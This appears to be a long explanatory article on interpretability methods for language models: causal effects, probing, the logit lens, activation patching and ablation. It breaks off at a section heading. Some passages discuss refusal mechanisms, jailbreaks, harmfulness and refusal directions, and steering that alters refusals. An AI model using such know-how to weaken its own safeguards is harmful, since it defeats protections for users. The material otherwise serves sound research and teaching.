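# Inferring what a neural network's internal parts cause from where signals occur inside it

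## What does it mean for a part of a network to cause an output?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a network while it runs, change some of them, and observe what happens to the output. They often use these experiments to locate a function within the network, concluding, for example, that one part of a language model stores facts about cities or that another part makes the model refuse a request. Whether the experiments support such a conclusion depends on what "this part causes that output" means, and people use the phrase in several senses.

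Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model will very probably continue with "Paris". *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability methods to non-experts, pairs this prompt with "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". Suppose a researcher looks inside the model near the end of its computation, at the word "in", and finds numbers that decode to "Paris". The researcher then overwrites them with the corresponding numbers from the Colosseum sentence, a technique called activation patching, and the answer changes to "Rome". These results don't show whether the model worked out the city at "in" or worked it out several steps earlier, at "Tower", and then passed the result to "in".

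### What a transformer computes

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. For each token position, an attention head computes how much weight to give that position and the ones before it, then brings in a transformed mixture of the information at those positions. An MLP layer applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly moves and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

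A component is any part of the network that you can study separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Its activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Activations change with every prompt, but the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

Components do not replace one another's results. Each adds its output to a running sum at its token position, and this sum is the residual stream. For a model with $L$ layers, the sum at one position after the last layer is

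$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a_l + m_l\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_l$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, normalisation, that comes before each component's input.) At the last position the model converts the final sum into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Since $h_L$ is a sum, the logit for "Paris" splits into one contribution per component, provided one holds the final rescaling factor fixed, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show.

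In this design, only attention heads carry information from one token position to another. In the Eiffel Tower case, whatever the model retrieves at "Tower" can therefore influence the word after "in" only if a head carries it to "in". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". One head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP layer combines the two names and recalls the sport. Another head takes the result to "plays", where the model predicts "basketball". The vector at "plays" then contains the sport, although no component recalled it there.

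### A causal graph with known equations

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly determines. Researchers in medicine or economics have to infer this graph from data, but a neural network's graph is already known because the program that runs the network specifies it completely. McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt as the external conditions and the activations and logits as the variables inside the system, each set by a fixed function of the variables upstream. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(Z = z')$, replaces the function that normally sets $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves every other function unchanged.

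Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that one can run a language model twice on the same prompt, changing a single number between runs, and compare the outcomes. A drug trial can't make this comparison for an individual patient, because the same patient can't both take the drug and not take it on the same day.

None of this reveals what the parts do. McGrath and colleagues observe that researchers know a network's causal model "with complete certainty", down to each parameter, but the parameters have no obvious meaning. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made the same point about image recognition in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* A network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code, and each of its millions of weights can be inspected after training, yet nobody they knew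 felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Interpretability researchers now have many more tools, but Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. A circuit is a small subgraph that suffices to reproduce a behaviour. They tested their own method on artificial transformers with circuits that the designers had built in.

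One problem is that the graph rules out little. In principle, every component can read what any earlier component added to the residual stream, so nearly every possible arrow exists. The equations give a head's output as a function of many numbers, but it takes experiments to tell whether that function amounts to "find the city" or "copy whatever is at the last landmark".

### Total, direct and indirect effects

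Let $Y$ be some measure of the output, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Let $Z$ be a component, $z$ its ordinary value on the prompt, and $z'$ a value that the researcher substitutes. The total effect of the substitution is the change in $Y$ when all later parts respond to it:

$$TE = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y$$

The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when the researcher holds all the other components, $M$, at their original values $m$:

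$$DE = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z = z', M = m)) - Y$$

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the direct effect as an intervention on a single arrow of the graph, where the output receives the new value while everything else still receives the old one.

An indirect effect needs a mediator, which is a variable that lies on a causal path between an input and an output. The standard illustration is a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin, and the aspirin also acts on the disease, so aspirin mediates part of what the drug does. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads in the same way. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the indirect effect through $Z$ is

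$$IE = Y(x, Z = z(x')) - Y(x)$$

Here the prompt stays the same, and only the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other prompt. One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and they recorded the proportional increase, 92.6, as the total effect of changing the word. To measure how much of that effect passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it had taken under "man".

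A toy network illustrates the differences. Component A outputs 1 if the prompt names the Eiffel Tower and 0 if it names the Colosseum. Component B doubles A's output. Component C applies the same rule as A to the prompt, without using A's output. The network's output $Y$ is the sum of the three components' outputs.

| What the researcher does | A | B | C | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
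| Runs the Eiffel prompt | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | |
| Sets A to 0 and lets B respond (total effect of A) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Sets A to 0 and holds B at 2 (direct effect of A) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Keeps A at 1 and gives B the value it has when A is 0 (effect of A by way of B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Runs the Colosseum prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Keeps the Colosseum prompt and sets A to 1 (effect of the input by way of A) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

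The literature uses "indirect effect" for both "by way of" rows. Vig and colleagues use it for the last row, where 3 of the 4 points that separate the two prompts run through A. McGrath and colleagues use it for the earlier row, where 2 of the 3 points that A contributes reach the output through a later component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses it for changing a component and letting everything after it respond, which McGrath and colleagues call the total effect. Vig and colleagues' usage follows Judea Pearl's definition from causal inference and is the best default. Numbers from papers that use the term differently need converting before they can be compared.

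The components' effects add up in the toy network because every step is linear, but real transformers are not linear. Suppose a fourth component adds 2 points whenever A and C both output 1. The Eiffel prompt now scores 6 and the Colosseum prompt still scores 0. Setting A to 1 in the Colosseum run still raises the score by 3, but setting A to 0 in the Eiffel run now lowers it by 5, so A's effect depends on the run in which it is tested. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this 2-point difference an interaction and prove that one can arise for any transformer component whose effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. (They call the 5 the "natural" indirect effect and the 3 the "pure" one, whereas Vig and colleagues, following Pearl, call the 3 "natural".) Vig and colleagues had been surprised to find that direct and indirect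 effects roughly summed to the total. The later paper suggests that there was little interaction in their pronoun experiments because the paired sentences differed only in "she" and "he".

A large direct effect is also poor evidence about where a computation took place. As McGrath and colleagues note, only components at the final token position can directly affect the next word, because signals from earlier positions must first pass through an attention head. If an MLP layer at the earlier token "Tower" computes that the city is Paris, its direct effect on the answer is zero.

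### Four meanings of "it comes from here"

Someone who says that the output "Paris" comes from the words "Eiffel Tower" means that those words made the difference. Which input made the difference depends on what the prompt is compared with. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives examples using the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version identifies the parts that track the language. Comparing prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" identifies whatever determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

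People often mean the part of the network that computed the output's content. In the Eiffel Tower case, this would be the part that derived the city from the landmark.

Others mean that the part stores the knowledge behind the output. The link between the tower and Paris persists when no prompt is running, so it must be stored in the weights, and may be spread over several layers. *Weight Patching* (2026), which compares a base model with a specialised version of it, treats activation swaps as evidence of how information flows and where it collects, but bases claims about where knowledge is stored on experiments with the parameters themselves.

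An engineer who wants to change a model's answer may care only about the best place to intervene, which may differ from all the others. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites work on how models represent attributes of their users, in which changing the model's behaviour required intervening at later layers than the one where the attribute was easiest to read. Barez and colleagues warn that a researcher can identify a mechanism and validate it causally, yet still lack reliable control over the behaviour.

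So for one five-word prompt, the four claims could be about the words "Eiffel Tower", an MLP layer at "Tower", the weights of that layer and some before it, and the residual stream at "in". All four could be true at once. Errors arise when researchers use an experiment that supports one claim as evidence for another. Usually, they show that changing a place changes the answer and conclude that this place computed the answer.

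### Origin and relay

An origin is the part that computes the content in question from inputs that did not yet carry it in usable form. A relay passes content on towards the output without creating it.

The words "in usable form" are needed because the prompt already determines the answer. Anyone who knows some geography can get from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", so in a loose sense the information is present from the first layer. But the early vectors contain nothing that a later component could treat as "Paris" without doing the lookup itself. The boundary is a little fuzzy, since what counts as usable depends on what the later components can do.

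Studies of factual recall give examples of the final position both relaying content and creating it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that certain attention heads attend to the subject of the sentence. For "The Eiffel Tower", what they extract from the subject's last token decodes to "Paris" and "France", which suggests that the final position receives the answer more or less ready-made. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) finds that, for questions about capitals, attention heads bring the name of the country to the final position, where it becomes noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. The final position therefore relays the country and apparently creates the capital. The paper also finds signs that one head does part of the conversion from country to capital, so a single component may move one piece of content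 and create another.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes delivering a finished answer from supplying an input to later computation. A language model first answers a question about ownership with a name. It then sees a register that matches names to locker codes and has to give the code for that name. The researchers replace the activation at the name with one from a second run, which had a different owner and a different register. If the model gives the code from the second run, the new activation has in effect delivered a finished answer. If the model gives the code listed for the new name in the first run's register, which neither run would have produced alone, the activation supplied only a name and later parts computed the code. If both runs used the same register, these two codes would be identical and the test could not tell the two cases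 apart.

Every activation has earlier causes, so it is easy to stop searching for an origin too soon. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses how a small model, Pythia 70M, continues numbered lists. An earlier study had traced this behaviour to a pattern of activity in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the resulting diagram showed no causes for the pattern. Mueller repeated the search to explain the pattern itself instead of the model's output, and found a chain of detectors leading to it. The chain starts in the first layer with detectors for particular numbers, followed by detectors for runs of numbers and then for increasing runs. The original search had missed these detectors because it kept only parts with a measurable effect on the final output.

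Following the arrows backwards can also mislead, because a cause of a cause of the output need not make any difference to the output. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but would still have survived if there had been no boulder.

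Every causal chain can be traced back to the prompt, but that is the right answer only for someone asking about the input. A claim about where an output originates therefore has to specify which content it is about and what the comparison is. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but misses any part that makes the answer a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. In the Eiffel Tower example, "the answer originates at the word 'in'" is too vague to test. An experiment could refute the more specific claim that, compared with the Colosseum prompt, the model first turns the landmark into a city at the word "in".

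## What can be concluded from a part being active?

The claim that a model derives "Paris" from "the Eiffel Tower" at the word "in" is easiest to start testing by observation. A researcher runs the model on many landmark prompts without changing anything inside it, records the activations at "in", and checks whether the city can be read from them. If it can, the information is present there, but this doesn't establish whether the model uses it there or which part derived it.

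### Three ways to read an activation

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The researcher collects activations from one layer and token position for many landmarks, labels each with the landmark's city, and fits the classifier on some of them. A linear probe scores each city with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and picks the city with the highest score. Its accuracy on the remaining landmarks measures how well it predicts the city.

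Another approach is to look for single units that respond to one thing. These may be neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and training pushes most of the coefficients $z_i$ to zero. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which its coefficient is large. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate such a name as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples. The name should also predict when the feature is active on new text, including text chosen to look like a match for the name without being one.

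The logit lens needs no training. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. The lens takes the model's final conversion into logits and applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer $l$, as if that layer were the last:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, and Norm is the normalisation before it. The lens can work because each layer only adds to the running sum, which tends to keep the vectors in one coordinate system. But as the post points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the lens's output would then be meaningless. The tuned lens, a later variant, first applies a learned correction to each layer.

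### What each kind of evidence licenses

Judea Pearl's work on causal inference sorts causal questions into three rungs, each needing stronger evidence than the one below. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the rungs to a model that refuses some requests. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

| Rung | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it does not support |
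|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the one refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, would a particular change have led to refusal? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

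Probes, feature names and the logit lens all give evidence of association, the first rung of the causal ladder. Papers often describe this evidence in words that belong to a higher rung, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They were assessing how the claims were worded, and many of the findings may be sound.

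### Does the probe find the content or work it out?

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has computed. Given enough training data, a large enough probe could learn to map a first-layer vector for "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

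A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

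*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as one. A control task gives a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for a control task therefore just memorises each word's tag, which makes the control task an odd baseline for a task that depends on context.

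### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, used the information that probes could read. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label, then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

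Across six properties tested in BERT, a probe's accuracy at reading a property did not correlate with how much removing that property reduced word prediction accuracy. A probe read coarse parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing them cut word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Probes were 85% accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information left word prediction at 94%. When BERT had to fill in a masked word, as it was trained to do, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since the experiment tested only what happened after the removal.

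Many later studies deleted only the single direction that their probe had found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a newly fitted probe can read $y$ from the second. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, new probes likewise recovered the original accuracy after the deletion. When Jiang repeated the deletion until no linear probe worked, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy on the task. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%, so most of the models' performance depended on some information that had looked unused.

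*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. In 25 cases where the model had suppressed the true answer, deleting the probe's direction never restored it, while deleting a direction tied to the false word restored it in 11. The probe's direction is clearly a poor means of controlling this behaviour. But the true-false distinction may have survived the deletion, so the model could still depend on it.

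### Selective units that hardly matter

A neuron that fires for only one category looks like the part responsible for it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, checked this in image classifiers. For each unit they compared its average activity on its favourite class, $\mu_{max}$, with its average on all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

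$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A selectivity score of 1 means that the unit responds to a single class. Units were then set to zero one at a time to measure the damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity barely correlated with damage (0.095). In one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so the more selective units tended to matter less.

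*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. Removing one selective unit often greatly reduced performance on a few classes while barely changing the average, and selectivity predicted that reduction reasonably well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that redundancy is a further complication, because other units may compensate for the missing one. So the original finding doesn't make selective units irrelevant, but selectivity alone is a bad guide to which units a network needs.

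Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a language model, Gemma-2-9B, that they had told to give false answers to true-or-false questions. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in it would shift the model between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing sets of shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, while removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap shrank to 12% against 8.5% on statements not used to choose the features, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

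### When an earlier variable drives both

Information can predict a model's output very well even if the model doesn't use it to produce that output. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and its early layers detect harm. This detection separately influences a mechanism that refuses requests and a component, A, that only makes replies more formal. Each distinguishes harmful from harmless requests correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

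| | Refused when A is active | Refused when A is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless requests | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| All requests | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

In the bottom row, A looks like a refusal component. Within each type of request, though, the refusal rate is the same whether or not A is active, and switching A off would not change it. Harmfulness is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. Joshi and colleagues say confounding is why a layer that predicts refusal accurately may have no effect on it.

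Many studies of refusal compared harmful prompts that a model refused with harmless ones that it answered, so harm and refusal always occurred together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined exceptions to this pattern in three chat models. At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful prompts that the model accepted resembled those for harmful prompts it refused. A few tokens later, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for harmless prompts it accepted. A "refusal" probe at the earlier token could therefore be detecting harm.

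The researchers confirmed the difference by intervening. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and the models normally answered "No". Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction produced answers like "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction still produced "No".

When there are no exceptions to study, researchers can try to adjust for the confounder statistically. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues did this for toxic replies in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (2024), because a topic such as politics may both activate certain neurons and attract toxic language. After adjustment, responsibility for toxicity looked more evenly spread across the MLP layers of two small models. The experiment was preliminary and used only three broad topics, which had similar rates of toxicity. Adjustment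 also works only for confounders that researchers have measured.

### Signals that come before the output

A signal that appears before an output did not necessarily cause it. A cause must come before its effect, but confounders and their other effects can also come before the output. Component A becoming active before the refusal is therefore not enough to conclude that it caused the refusal.

The issue arises with chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) trained probes on the last token before the reasoning, using five models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. On three of the four, the probes usually predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, logic problems, where written reasoning generally helped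 most. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) similarly predicted whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning.

In both studies, the evidence for a causal role comes from steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations. In the tool experiments, steering reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. Cox and colleagues also reversed many answers, but they steered at every later token, including those of the answer itself, so part of the effect may have come from changing the final word directly. In a model trained specifically to reason, they had some success reading the answer early but little success changing it.

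A probe may also be detecting something other than what its label suggests. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates. Their probe predicted the final answer at chance level sixteen tokens before the model's conclusion named it, and with 86% accuracy one token before. The increase could reflect a decision forming, or just the model preparing to write the next word. To distinguish these, they tested points where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate before it had named the right one. There, a probe for the upcoming name scored 97%, and a probe for the final answer scored 22%, compared with 19% for guessing.

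The pattern did not hold when Qwen3-8B answered exam questions with its reasoning mode on. In that experiment, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The two experiments also differed in task, token positions and probe, and the researchers could not identify which difference mattered.

### Does depth reveal function?

Plots of probe accuracy or lens output by layer can suggest that early layers do one job and late layers another, and experiments can support that interpretation. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to follow models answering multiple-choice questions. The valid options rose to the top of the lens's predictions in roughly the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came later. As a check, they copied activations from a sentiment task into a run on exam questions. The model still answered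 with one of the letters A to D when the activations were copied into early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied into late layers.

The check was necessary because information that can be read out at a layer may not be a step in the computation. In the same study, the first layer's top guess was usually a very common word, and the final layer overturned about 80% of those guesses in Pythia-6.9B. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes could distinguish navigation puzzles from logic puzzles at every layer of the model Chameleon-7B because the puzzles used different words, but interventions had an effect only in a narrow range of layers.

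Content is usually easiest to read at a different layer from the one where it matters most. In Jiang's pretrained models, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar order in multimodal models, where steering worked best before the content was most readable. One model, MiniCPM, had a late steering peak, though. Jiang also found that the pattern across layers depends on the task. A transformer could track bracket depth almost perfectly from its first layer, but built up the answer gradually when tracking whether a string contained an odd number of ones.

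### What observation does establish

Readings are an easy way to choose which parts to test. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing features picked using both the probe's weights and the features' activity flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features picked using the weights alone. Researchers have also used probe accuracy to select attention heads for steering a model towards truthful answers.

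An activation can be useful for prediction without any claim about what it causes. Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness reading to detect unsafe prompts, and it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for that purpose. A detector works as long as the activation correlates reliably with harm, including on prompts written to fool it.

Observation can also rule out some places as the origin. Within a single pass through a transformer, information moves only to later layers and to the same or later tokens. If "Paris" is already readable at "in" after layer 12, it must have originated in the first 12 layers, at "in" or an earlier token. This holds only if the probe isn't doing the lookup itself and is reading the city rather than something correlated with it. Even then, a later component could derive "Paris" again, and the answer might depend on that second derivation.

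Failing to read a signal at a layer is only weak evidence that the information is absent there. When nostalgebraist had GPT-2 repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a text, the logit lens showed the word at the final position only in the last few layers, although the model must have kept a record of it somewhere. Similarly, if a probe first finds "Paris" at layer 12, the model may have derived it at layer 5 in a form the probe couldn't read.

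## What does an intervention on a part show?

To learn whether a model uses content that a probe can read, a researcher has to change that content and rerun the rest of the model. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation with its value from a run on another prompt.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the method down into three runs:

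1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. All later layers then compute their outputs as usual.

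The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

The usual score starts from the logit difference, $LD$, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It expresses the effect of the patch as a fraction of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

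Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovered fraction is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap.

Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that a patch can score well by damaging the model's computation. If the patch makes every logit equal, the difference between the "Paris" and "Rome" logits becomes 0, which in this example gives a score of 0.5, even though the patch carried no information about Paris. Middling scores therefore need to be checked by looking at the two logits separately, which shows whether the patch raised "Paris" or only lowered "Rome".

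Researchers often start with a large target, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then narrow the search to attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. Some patch several layers together because single layers have small effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching those layers one by one. A peak found this way should be attributed to the whole group rather than to its middle layer.

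### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component's clean value is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that these tests can give opposite results.

In both circuits, components A and B feed component C, and only C feeds the output directly. All three components are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the first circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1, while in the second, C is 1 if either is 1.

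| Experiment | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND circuit, denoising A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still 0. Denoising therefore identifies only C, while noising identifies all three components. In the OR circuit, denoising identifies all three, but noising identifies only C because noising A or B alone leaves the other at 1.

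Denoising A and noising B put each circuit in the same state, with A at 1 and B at 0. The results differ because the researcher compares that state with the corrupted run when denoising and with the clean run when noising.

Real transformers can contain both a head that needs an earlier head's output, which behaves like an AND gate, and heads that can stand in for each other, which behave like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the combination into "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are needed. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean value already reflects what the earlier parts did in the clean run. Denoising a component that only relayed the result would also restore "Prize".

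### Choosing a replacement value

Patching and related methods differ in what they replace the activation with. Ablation is meant to remove a component's contribution, but later layers always receive some value from the component, and researchers disagree about which value represents no contribution.

| Method | Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The component may never output anything close to zero |
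| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of prompts | The average keeps whatever those prompts have in common |
| Resample ablation | The component's value on another prompt, chosen at random or to form a pair | The new value brings in information about the other prompt |
| Gaussian corruption | Random noise added to the vectors of key words, after which the researcher restores clean activations one at a time | The model never met such vectors in training |

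*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every prompt and later layers have adapted to that. Its output carries no information about the prompt, but setting it to zero could severely disrupt the model's output.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the output carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the information the replacement carries instead, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or combine signals that never occurred together in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage on average across the task's prompts.

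One test used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as random resampling. None of these replacements contains information about the particular prompt, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. On this task, most of the damage that zero ablation measured for a typical component was therefore an artefact of the zeros.

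Replacing activations with zeros isn't always so misleading. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on grammar tests. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the drops in performance from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school maths problems by similar amounts with either method, about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages. The poor agreement in GPT-2 is a bigger problem than one exception among several would suggest, because GPT-2 has been a favourite test model in this field.

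### How corruption and metric change the result

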